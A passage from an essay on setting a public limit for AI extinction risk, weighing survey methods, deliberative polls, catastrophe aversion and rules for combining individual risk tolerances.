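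The size of the majority for safety also varies with the question. The September poll *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters which they prioritised most in AI, and 76% chose safety while 12% chose innovation. In SARA, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Both majorities are larger than the one in the conjoint, perhaps because respondents to a one-line question can choose safety without giving anything up. Ratings of importance don't even require a choice, since a respondent can give both goals the top rating. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

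In response to almost every question of this kind, people say they want more safety and would accept slower AI development to get it, especially in rich countries. These answers can help a government decide whether to regulate at all, but choosing between a risk limit of 1% and one of 0.01% requires a number, and economists have spent decades documenting the problems with asking people for one.

### When the numbers don't change the answer

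In *contingent valuation*, economists ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a clean bay or the survival of an owl species. The answers are "contingent" on an imaginary market. Respondents face much the same task when asked about extinction risk, except that the question uses probabilities or years of delay instead of dollars.

William Desvousges and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of the problems with this kind of survey in the early 1990s. They asked people how much their households would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group was told that 2,000 birds died each year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered only 10% more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

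Economists call this insensitivity to scope. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that the amount they would pay depends on how they feel about that picture and hardly at all on the number of birds.

Defenders of contingent valuation point out that Desvousges and colleagues interviewed shoppers in malls, which is not how a careful survey recruits people. The study also told respondents that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, and people might reasonably regard all three as negligible. Exxon paid for the study while it was facing a large claim for killing birds. The economist Richard Carson later reviewed tests of this kind and found that in most of them people offered more money for a larger benefit, though their offers often rose by a much smaller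 proportion than the benefit did.

If people answer by picturing a disaster, they may give the same answer whether it kills a tenth of humanity or everybody. In that case, leaving "catastrophic" undefined would have made little difference to SARA's results. That would still be a problem, because a limit for extinction ought to differ from a limit for a disaster that most people survive.

Small probabilities cause a similar problem. Someone who would pay $100 to reduce her yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 should pay about $200 for a reduction of two in 100,000, since both amounts are small compared with her income. In 1999 James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed 25 contingent valuation studies of health risks. Most of the studies couldn't be used to test whether people answered this way. In those that could, people usually offered more for a larger reduction, but the increase was much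 less than proportional.

This makes the resulting values close to arbitrary. Suppose people say they would pay $100 to reduce their risk of death, whether the reduction is one in 100,000 or one in 10,000. The first answer implies a value of a statistical life of $10 million and the second a value of $1 million, so the result depends on which reduction the researcher chose to ask about.

A limit on extinction risk could be just as arbitrary. If people read both 1% and 0.01% as "a small chance that everyone dies", then about half the SARA sample might also have refused at 0.01%, and a newspaper could have reported that the public's limit was a hundred times lower.

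Better explanations help somewhat. In 2001, Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham asked people how much they would pay for a car safety device, and showed some of them the risk as an array of dots or on a logarithmic scale. Those people's answers were nearly proportional to the reduction in risk, while the answers of people who saw no picture were not. The risks in that study were a few in 100,000, which can be shown with dots on a single page. Showing a risk of one in 30 million the same way, at 25,000 dots a page, would take 1,200 pages with one dot in a different colour.

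### Saying it and doing it

People also tell interviewers they would pay more than they actually pay when the money is real, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet compared hypothetical and real payments across 29 experiments and found that people overstated the amount by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies and found a median factor of only 1.35, with a few studies far above it.

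Respondents in SARA did not have to give up anything, such as a medicine or a pay rise, to support a ten-year delay. If they overstated the delay they would accept as much as people in List and Gallet's experiments overstated payments, they would really accept little more than three years. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies, because researchers measure hypothetical bias by repeating an experiment with real stakes. They can do that with real money for a coffee mug or a charitable donation, but not with a risk of extinction.

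Survey answers have no real consequences, and it is unclear whether this makes people seem more or less willing to accept risk than they are. People may refuse a 1% risk of extinction more readily than they would if a cure for their own cancer depended on accepting it. But someone who accepts the risk in a survey might also refuse it if the decision were real.

Conjoint experiments have done better in at least one test against real behaviour. Some Swiss towns used to decide by secret ballot which immigrants could become citizens, based on a leaflet describing each applicant. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues gave Swiss survey respondents similar descriptions and asked them to choose. Applicants' characteristics had much the same effects in the survey as in the real votes, and the match was especially close when the survey showed two applicants side by side, the format Lundgren and Tallberg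 used. But the Swiss respondents faced a kind of decision that voters in their country had really made, about people like those they met every day.

### Buying safety and selling it

People demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that the price people asked was on average about seven times what they would pay for the same thing. The gap was small for ordinary goods and much larger for things people don't usually trade, such as health, safety and the environment.

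Asking people how much risk they would accept is asking them to sell their safety. Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter and SARA's 1% gamble both take this form, while the delay question asks people to buy safety with time. The evidence on prices suggests that a survey of sellers will find a lower tolerance for risk than a survey of buyers, though in theory both could reveal the same preference. The public are sellers if they have a right not to be exposed to the danger, and buyers if developers are entitled to go ahead unless someone stops them. Whoever writes the question therefore has to take a side in the dispute about consent before anyone answers.

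In a 1989 textbook on contingent valuation, Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson reported that when researchers asked people what compensation they would accept, often half or more rejected the question. Some refused to sell at any price, and others demanded an infinite sum. Economists call these protest answers and commonly remove them before calculating an average, on the grounds that the person objected to the exercise instead of valuing anything.

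Half of the SARA sample refused a 1% risk. Some of them may have weighed the gamble and found the risk too high, but many may think that nobody should bargain with the survival of others, and would have refused a one-in-a-million risk too. An interviewer could find out by asking why they refused.

Removing protest answers does less damage in a survey about the price of a wetland. In a survey about extinction risk, it would remove the people who hold that such risk requires consent, and leave the limit to those willing to accept some risk in exchange for benefits. If a fifth of a sample refuses on principle, counting them as having zero tolerance makes the average a fifth lower than dropping them would. The median will also be lower, possibly by much more. Neither treatment is neutral, and the choice between them could change the limit by more than any improvement in sampling would.

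### The NOAA panel and Hausman

The dispute over whether to use such surveys became serious after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Few Americans would ever visit the place, but many were upset by the damage, and the state wanted to put a dollar value on it. Carson and colleagues surveyed American households for the state and found that the median household would pay $31 to prevent a similar spill, or about $2.8 billion for the whole country. Exxon funded research that criticised the method, including the study of the birds.

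The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing such damage, so it asked a panel of social scientists for advice. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired the panel. In 1993 the panel concluded that contingent valuation could produce estimates reliable enough for a court to use as the starting point in assessing damages.

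The panel attached demanding conditions to that approval. Interviews should preferably be face to face. Interviewers should ask what people would pay rather than what they would accept, and frame the question as a vote for or against a specific policy at a specific cost. They should remind respondents of what else they could do with the money, allow them not to answer, and ask the reasons for a yes or a no. The panel would regard a survey as unreliable if the answers didn't vary adequately with the scope of the damage, or if respondents didn't understand the task or believe the scenario.

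Asking people for the highest extinction risk they would accept breaks two of these rules, because it asks them to sell and leaves them to come up with a number. SARA's question about a ten-year delay is much closer to what the panel wanted. It describes a policy, the delay it would cause and its effect on the risk, and respondents say whether they support it. Asking different people about different delays and risk reductions would show how long the public would wait for a given reduction in risk, but it would not directly show the highest risk they would accept. The hardest condition to meet may be that respondents believe the scenario. Someone who is told that the risk is 5% may think it is 50% or zero, and will answer based on that belief.

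Jerry Hausman, an economist who had edited a collection of critical papers from a conference sponsored by Exxon, reviewed the method again in 2012 in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*. After two more decades of research, he wrote, people still overstated what they would pay, demanded far more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, and failed to respond properly to the scope of what they were valuing. He thought this was because respondents have no stable preferences about these matters and invent an answer on the spot. He considered it better to have no number than to use one from these surveys, and would leave such decisions to expert opinion.

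Carson replied in the same issue of the journal that these problems mostly come from badly designed surveys, and that governments have to make decisions about things that have no price anyway. If governments refuse to ask people how much they value those things, they may in practice value them at zero.

Hausman's explanation is more plausible for extinction than for oil spills. Most people have seen a beach, but few have asked themselves whether they would risk the human species for a longer life, and someone who first meets that question in an online survey may well make up an answer. His remedy is less convincing, since expert opinions on nuclear accidents once ranged over a factor of a thousand even though the experts agreed on the physics. Experts choosing between 1% and 0.001% also have no experience to prepare them for that judgement.

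Researchers could apply the NOAA panel's standard inexpensively by repeating the SARA gamble with three groups, offering one a risk of 1%, another 0.1% and the third 0.001%. If the share who refused fell steeply as the risk fell, the answers would help show where people's limits lie. If about half refused in every group, nobody could use the answers to set a limit, but they would still be good evidence that many people don't want anyone to take this gamble for them.

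## Whether uninformed answers should count

People can answer a survey question about human extinction without ever having thought about it. A government could use their answers as given, or it could look for their *informed preferences*, meaning what they would want after learning and weighing the relevant facts. With AI, the two could differ greatly. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents to a 2025 survey in French-speaking Switzerland said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some who felt they knew too little, so the true share is probably higher.

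### The case for informed preferences

In a 1977 essay, John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, which show in what they say and do, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Someone who reaches for a glass of poison because she thinks it is water has a manifest preference for drinking it, but giving it to her would not help her. Harsanyi thought social policy should aim to satisfy true preferences. Even the economists' case for relying on people's choices assumes that people are informed, because a worker's pay can show how much he wanted in return for facing a danger only if he knew about the danger.

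Some opinions about AI rest on mistakes. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why some Americans rejected the claim that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. About 9% of them said AI would stay under human control, often because they believed a computer can only do what people program it to do. That belief is wrong, because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out each behaviour. People whose answers depend on it might change them if they learned this. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Some of these people may also have been wrong about the facts, but a person who ranks climate change above AI may just have different priorities.

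In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that policy may also disregard some preferences that involve no mistake, and that people often set such preferences aside themselves. Someone who speaks at a public meeting has to give reasons that others might accept, and so tends to drop the purely selfish ones. An investor might privately accept a 5% risk of everyone's death because her shares would triple in value, but she would be unlikely to say so to her neighbours. If she fills in a survey alone, she doesn't have to justify her answer to anyone.

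The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, is more concerned about misjudged odds. He argues that people overrate dangers that come easily to mind and largely ignore how likely a danger is when it frightens them. In an experiment he cites, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. Sunstein concludes that a democratic government should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors.

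### Beliefs about the risk and tolerance for it

Information could change a person's tolerance for risk, which is how much risk they would take for a given benefit. It could also change their beliefs about the size of the risk or about the benefits without changing their tolerance.

A nurse might accept at most a 1% risk of extinction in return for cures for most diseases. She has read that the risk is about 0.1%, so she supports AI development. Then she learns that it is 10% and starts campaigning to stop it. If a pollster questioned her before and after, her answer on whether development should continue would change from yes to no, but the highest risk she would accept would still be 1%.

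If most people are like the nurse, it doesn't matter much that they are badly informed about the size of the risk, because experts can estimate it and the public only has to say how much risk is acceptable.

Beliefs about the benefits are harder to separate from tolerance. If the nurse learns that narrower, safer AI systems could deliver most of the same cures, she would gain less from the dangerous kind, so her limit should fall even though she weighs death against disease exactly as before. A question can avoid this problem by spelling out what people would gain compared with what they would have anyway, which a question about whether AI is "worth the risk" doesn't do.

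The nurse's tolerance might also change without any new facts. She might work out that a 1% risk to eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and lower her limit to 0.1%. She might then raise it to 3% after a month on a cancer ward. Harsanyi's definition assumes that enough information and careful thought would lead her to one answer, but her answer may depend on what she thought about last.

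People's beliefs about the risk might also affect the limit they name, though logically they needn't. Someone who hears that experts put the risk at 10% may think 1% is small. Researchers could test this by telling half of a sample that the risk is 0.1% and the other half that it is 10%, then asking both groups for their limits. If the limits differed much, it would be harder to justify having experts estimate the risk and the public set the limit.

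### Who does the informing

Researchers cannot observe informed preferences, only what people say after a particular briefing. Some hope to use AI models to simulate well-informed citizens, but this failed when *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested it against a real case. In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. At the start, 57% of the panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction, and at the end 59% did. The researchers built simulated citizens from the real members' survey records, but the simulations reproduced neither the members' starting opinions nor their later changes. After the simulated debates, a majority of the simulated citizens always favoured halting construction.

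Whoever writes the briefing can also steer the result without including anything false. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about extinction had the least. The researchers recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Sunstein regards this habit as an error that governments should guard against. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to build support for regulation, but an AI company could use the same method with stories about patients AI had helped cure.

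Replacing people's answers with the ones they would supposedly give if they knew more also seems paternalistic. Democracies count the votes of people who know nothing about the candidates, and have good reason to, because tests of knowledge can be abused. Southern states in the US once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. In a related objection to Sunstein, Dan Kahan and colleagues argued in 2006 that people's views about danger often express their values, including how they think society should be organised, so an expert who corrects an apparent error may be overriding a value.

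The objection that it is paternalistic to discount uninformed answers is weaker when those answers would put other people in danger. Paternalism means overriding a person for their own good, but someone who accepts a 10% risk of extinction accepts it for everyone, so a government that discounts their answer is protecting the rest of us.

Overriding an uninformed refusal is harder to justify than disregarding uninformed consent. In medicine, a patient's consent must be informed, but a refusal need not be. An English court held in 1992 that a competent adult may refuse treatment for irrational reasons, or for no reason. People who think extinction risk requires consent can therefore disregard an uninformed yes but still count an uninformed no. Someone who wants to average everyone's tolerance can't do this, because excluding only the uninformed people who said yes would bias the average downward.

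### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human data and so may be better able to understand human goals. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

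Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Counting each range as its midpoint, the mean estimate among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of them gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the event was, because the median could only move by a whole range.

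This audience was far from typical. Its median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may also be more open to its argument than most. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees are in the matched sample, and some of those may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

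The choice of speaker limits the result just as much. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and no sceptic spoke to a similar audience for comparison. A good sceptic might have moved the same people in the opposite direction, and either talk would have left its audience better informed.

Before the event, newcomers to the subject gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew it well. Afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The newcomers moved away from the people who had already considered the matter, whereas we might expect them to move closer if the event had brought them nearer to a considered opinion. They also gained the most confidence. The groups are small, so this is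 only weak evidence that people can feel much better informed without agreeing more with those who know the subject.

Kestin and Soares measured beliefs about the size of the risk. Like the nurse, the attendees may not have changed their limit on how much risk they would accept.

### What insiders expect to gain

Beliefs about the benefits differ even more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic staff with US adults. Charles Jones, whose growth models appear above, is a co-author. The paper found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think that by then AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work.

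The surveys covered 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The researchers also used an economic model to calculate the US growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees.

Jones's single gamble shows how much this might matter. Suppose that consumption per person grew at those rates forever if AI went well, and at 2% without AI. With γ = 2, the break-even risk would be 3.4% for someone with the public's expectations and 5.7% for someone with the staff's. With logarithmic utility, the figures would be about 20% and 52%. If AI developers accept more risk than the public, it may be because they are more tolerant of risk, or only because they expect larger benefits.

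The staff use the most capable models every day, and 59% of them say that AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. This experience is a reason to treat them as the informed group, but they also chose to work for an AI company and gain if it succeeds. PyTorchKR notes that the two groups have similar views of what AI can do now, so a briefing on its present abilities would probably not bring their forecasts together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found wide gaps between experts and the public over what AI will do to employment, the economy and healthcare.

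The figures for the public also leave out the 12% to 21% of respondents (depending on the question) who said they didn't know. Researchers often drop such answers, but in a survey of risk tolerance this excludes the people most aware of how little they know.

### Being informed when experts disagree

If being informed meant knowing the true size of the risk, nobody would qualify. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because some of their estimates were very high. More discussion doesn't necessarily bring estimates much closer together. The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks studying each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both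 groups were far better informed than almost any survey respondent, but their final medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

Interviewers can brief people on the range of expert opinion and why experts disagree, but they can't honestly tell them which estimate is right. To say how much risk they would tolerate, people need to understand how large a 1% risk is, what they might gain, how uncertain those gains are, and whether they could get them more safely by waiting. They can learn all of this without deciding whether the sceptics or the worried experts are right. The dispute about benefits is harder to set aside, but an interviewer can describe several possible outcomes and ask people for the most risk they would accept for each.

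### Random samples with time to think

A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, tries to provide this kind of understanding. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers first poll a random, representative sample. The participants then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, after which the organisers poll them again. The second poll is meant to show what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity.

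Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several such polls on AI. One, with Meta, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108 who only answered the surveys. Arnesen, Tai and Serban studied how the effects of deliberation varied between groups of participants. They note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier research found deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. The Harvard event made its audience more worried. These results are compatible because Meta's participants mainly discussed how chatbots should behave, but they show that the direction of change may depend a lot on the subject and on who runs the event.

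The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with several companies on another forum, about AI agents. Participants were cautious about high-stakes uses but more open to them if there were safeguards. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. None of these polls was about extinction, so they don't show how a balanced briefing would change the public's limit.

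A deliberative poll can decide an important question about a dangerous technology. In South Korea's Shin-Kori poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, more than a third of the panel were undecided at the start and only about 3% at the end. The government had promised to respect the result, and it resumed construction.

Random selection reduces the problem of self-selection but doesn't remove it. The organisers of the Swiss assembly wrote to 7,000 people. Of the 734 who completed the survey, 177 were willing to give up four days, so the organisers could choose from only about 2.5% of the people they had invited. In the end, 40 took part. The EPFL AI Center found that the volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. It partly corrected for this when it selected the final group, but no one can correct for whatever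 makes a person want to spend two weekends discussing AI. Even a perfectly random group of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Someone also has to set the agenda. The Swiss participants chose their own issues and made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for human-made work. In the earlier survey, 63% of people were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but the assembly did not make extinction one of its five issues. Organisers of a deliberative poll can ask about extinction directly, but, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, participants can only choose between options that somebody else has written.

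Agreement at the end of a deliberation doesn't prove that it worked, either. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports experiments in which discussion brought the most extreme opinions in each group closer together, however participants had prepared. They may have been persuaded by better arguments, or may just have disliked disagreeing with each other. Information without discussion can move opinions further apart. When Kahan and colleagues gave Americans balanced information about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about, people with different cultural values disagreed more than they did in a group given no information.

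Supporters of citizens' assemblies still want to give them real power. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would limit assemblies to what they do well, which includes judging how much risk a society is prepared to bear but not diagnosing technical failures. This is close to letting the public set the limit on risk while someone else estimates how large the risk is.

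The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that participants stop being typical of the public once they have changed their minds. Everyone else would have to obey a decision they might disagree with, on the grounds that they would have agreed if they had taken part. Someone who thinks extinction risk needs consent would not count the informed agreement of 40 strangers as their own.

### A test for deliberation

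A better experiment would use several random panels, each briefed by a different team. Soares and people who share his view could write the materials for one panel, sceptics could write them for another, and the two sides could write a third set together. Before and after deliberating, each panel would give the highest extinction risk it would accept for the same stated benefits. A control group that received no briefing would do the same.

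Suppose the panels' median limits were 0.5%, 0.7% and 1%, and stayed there when the organisers asked again six months later. That would be good evidence that deliberation reveals something about the participants and not just about whoever briefed them. If the limits were instead 0.01% after one briefing and 5% after another, a government that used either figure would be letting the briefing team set the limit.

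Tracking how each person's opinion changed would also help. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, argue that whether deliberation reshuffles people's opinions may be more informative than whether it makes a group more or less polarised. If everyone's limit fell by about the same amount, a slanted briefing would be a likely explanation. It would be more plausible that people had weighed the arguments for themselves if some who used to agree now disagreed, and some who used to disagree now agreed.

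## From one person's tolerance to a limit for everyone

Even people who have heard every argument will name different limits, and a government can enforce only one. Before combining their answers, it needs to know what danger each person had in mind. A patient who accepts a 1% chance of dying in an operation hasn't agreed to a 1% chance that everyone dies, although her own chance of death is the same.

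If each of the eight billion people alive runs a separate 1% risk of dying, about 80 million die and humanity carries on. If they all share a single 1% risk, the expected number of deaths is the same, but either nobody dies or everyone does. Individual risk is the same in both cases, but societal risk is very different.

### Chosen and imposed risks

The patient also chose her operation, while anyone who accepts a risk of extinction accepts it for everybody else too. In the best-known attempt to measure how much choice matters, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from ones they don't, such as electricity supply. By that ratio, someone who would take a 1% risk for her own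 sake would accept only 0.001% from somebody else's project. HSE's limit for workers is only ten times its limit for the public, and that ratio would allow 0.1%.

Starr's method is poorly suited to extinction risk. He thought society had arrived at acceptable balances of risk and benefit by trial, error and correction, but nobody can correct an error that kills everyone. Past death rates also show only how much risk people put up with, which may be more than they would have accepted if they had known about the dangers and been able to stop them.

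### Whether it is worse to die together

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) calls people catastrophe averse if, among options with the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the one whose possible death tolls vary less. Whether that preference is sensible depends on the case. The US president and vice president fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling thought that if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should fly together. Each member's risk is the same either way, but flying together makes it far less likely that anyone will be left bereaved. Extinction would leave nobody bereaved either, but it is more like the presidential case because nobody would be left to take over.

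Others think it shouldn't matter whether people die together or separately. Linnerooth-Bayer points out in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* that most premature deaths do not happen in collective disasters. More people will die if a regulator spends money on preventing rare disasters when the same money would save more lives on the roads.

Some regulators nevertheless set stricter limits for large accidents. They draw a line on a graph to show the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. If the line has a slope of 1 on logarithmic scales, accidents that kill ten times as many people may happen at most a tenth as often, or a hundredth as often if the slope is 2. Rheinberger and Treich count any slope above 1 as catastrophe averse.

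These lines give strange results for extinction. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. Extending that limit to eight billion deaths, which nobody meant it to cover, gives a yearly limit of one in 800 billion with a slope of 1, or about one in 10<sup>20</sup> with a slope of 2. According to Chevalier, an asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation arrives about once in 700,000 years, so the risk from asteroids alone is about a million times the looser limit. Rheinberger and Treich complain that limits of this kind have no good theoretical foundation.

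They may not have much public support either. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people made choices about other people's lives. In 13 of them, participants were catastrophe *accepting*, meaning they preferred the option with more spread in the number of deaths. In three they were catastrophe averse, and three were mixed. In one study, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident or in separate ones. Only 20% chose the single accident, while 67% chose separate ones. In another study, participants said they would hold the authorities responsible for many small accidents but saw rare large ones as bad luck.

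People's answers depend on the kind of danger and on how the question is worded. One experiment found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents, and another found catastrophe acceptance for road accidents. In an experiment on wording by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save exactly 200 people, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

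Fairness also explains some of the results. In one study, 52 of 53 participants chose to divide a scarce serum equally among 100 islanders, giving everyone a small dose. Giving larger doses to half of the islanders would have led to the same expected number of deaths with less variation, but it would have left the other half unprotected. Participants nearly always preferred the option they thought fairer.

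Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that fairness of this kind conflicts with catastrophe aversion. For example, two patients may need a drug when only one dose is available. If one patient gets the whole dose, she lives and the other dies. If they share it, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. One death is expected in both cases, but sharing creates a 25% chance that both die. When two people's risks are independent, the chance that both die is the product of those risks, which for a given total is largest when the risks are equal. So anyone who always prefers to equalise risks must accept a greater chance of several deaths at once.

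The proof assumes that people's risks are independent, whereas extinction would strike everyone at once. Both a coin toss that kills both patients or neither and one that decides which of them dies are fair in Keeney's sense, so fairness gives no reason to prefer either. Some formulas for social welfare rank the first toss higher. Rheinberger and Treich describe one by the economist Marc Fleurbaey that penalises inequality between the people who live and the people who die. By that formula, a 1% risk of extinction is better than 80 million certain deaths, because everyone shares the same fate.

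None of the studies in the list put that choice to the public, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. They therefore provide little evidence about whether people would treat extinction as worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. The Australian SARA survey is only suggestive. Half the sample refused a 1% gamble that should have lengthened their own lives on average, but some of them may have doubted the benefits. A survey could measure the difference directly by asking each person for two limits, one for a risk to herself alone and one for a risk to everyone, and a policy on extinction should use only the second.

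### Combining five answers

Five people asked for the highest extinction risk they would accept in return for the same benefits might answer 0, 0.01%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The table shows four ways of turning these answers into a single limit, and how many of the five would face more risk than they accept if a project's risk equaled that limit.

| Rule | Limit | People exposed to more than they accept |
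|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2% | 4 of 5 |
| Median | 1% | 2 of 5 |
| Four in five must accept | 0.01% | 1 of 5 |
| Minimum | 0 | None |

The mean is higher than four of the five answers, because one person's 20% makes up most of the total. If that person said 100% instead, the mean would rise to 21.2%. Cautious people have much less influence, since nobody can answer below zero. If the person who said 1% switched to zero, the mean would fall only from 5.2% to 5%. So if people know the government will use the mean, anyone who wants a high limit has a reason to exaggerate.

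The median gives the same result as a majority vote on each project. A project with a 0.5% risk would get three votes out of five, and one with a 2% risk would get two. The person who said 20% would gain nothing by exaggerating, because any answer above 1% would have the same effect. The person who said 5% could move the limit only by pretending to accept less than 1%, which would lower it when she wants it higher. The median resists manipulation in this way as long as everyone prefers the closer of any two limits on the same side of their own tolerance.

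The median is less reliable when opinion splits evenly. If 50 people say zero and 50 say 5%, one more person can name any figure in between and set the limit for all 101. The split in the SARA sample suggests this could happen. The median also ignores how far people are from the middle. If the two highest answers were 1.1% and 1.2%, the limit would still be 1%.

Setting the limit at the lowest risk anyone says they would accept gives everyone a veto, whether or not they have a right to one. This rule needs no assumption about how to compare one person's gains with another's losses, because no gain to anyone else can outweigh a refusal. But in a survey of several thousand people, somebody will answer zero, perhaps by mistake, so anyone could predict a limit of zero without running the survey.

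A government could also require more than a bare majority to accept the risk, since extinction can't be undone. Many constitutions require a large majority for changes that later voters would find hard to undo. If four in five people had to accept the risk, the limit would be 0.01%, a hundred times stricter than the median.

### What Harsanyi's theorem requires

The usual argument for adding up people's interests comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it with very little mathematics. The theorem assumes that we should rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, both for each individual and for society, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It also assumes that if one prospect is at least as good as another for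 everyone, and better for someone, then it is better for society. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the main step with fruit, but it also applies to extinction. Suppose one coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both live or both die, while in another, Ann dies on heads and Bob dies on tails. If each of them cares only about their own survival, the tosses are equally good for both, because each person has a 50% chance of surviving either way. Society must therefore be indifferent between the tosses too. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions then has to treat a 1% risk of extinction like eight billion separate 1% risks, unless people themselves care whether others survive. Some critics avoid this conclusion by accepting the assumption about what is better for everyone only when outcomes are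 certain.

The theorem also leaves the weights open, and they can matter more than the survey answers. As in the barest model of the gamble, let *G* be what a person gains if AI goes well and *L* what she loses if everyone dies. Adding these up over everyone gives a break-even risk of

*p*\* = Σ*G* / (Σ*G* + Σ*L*).

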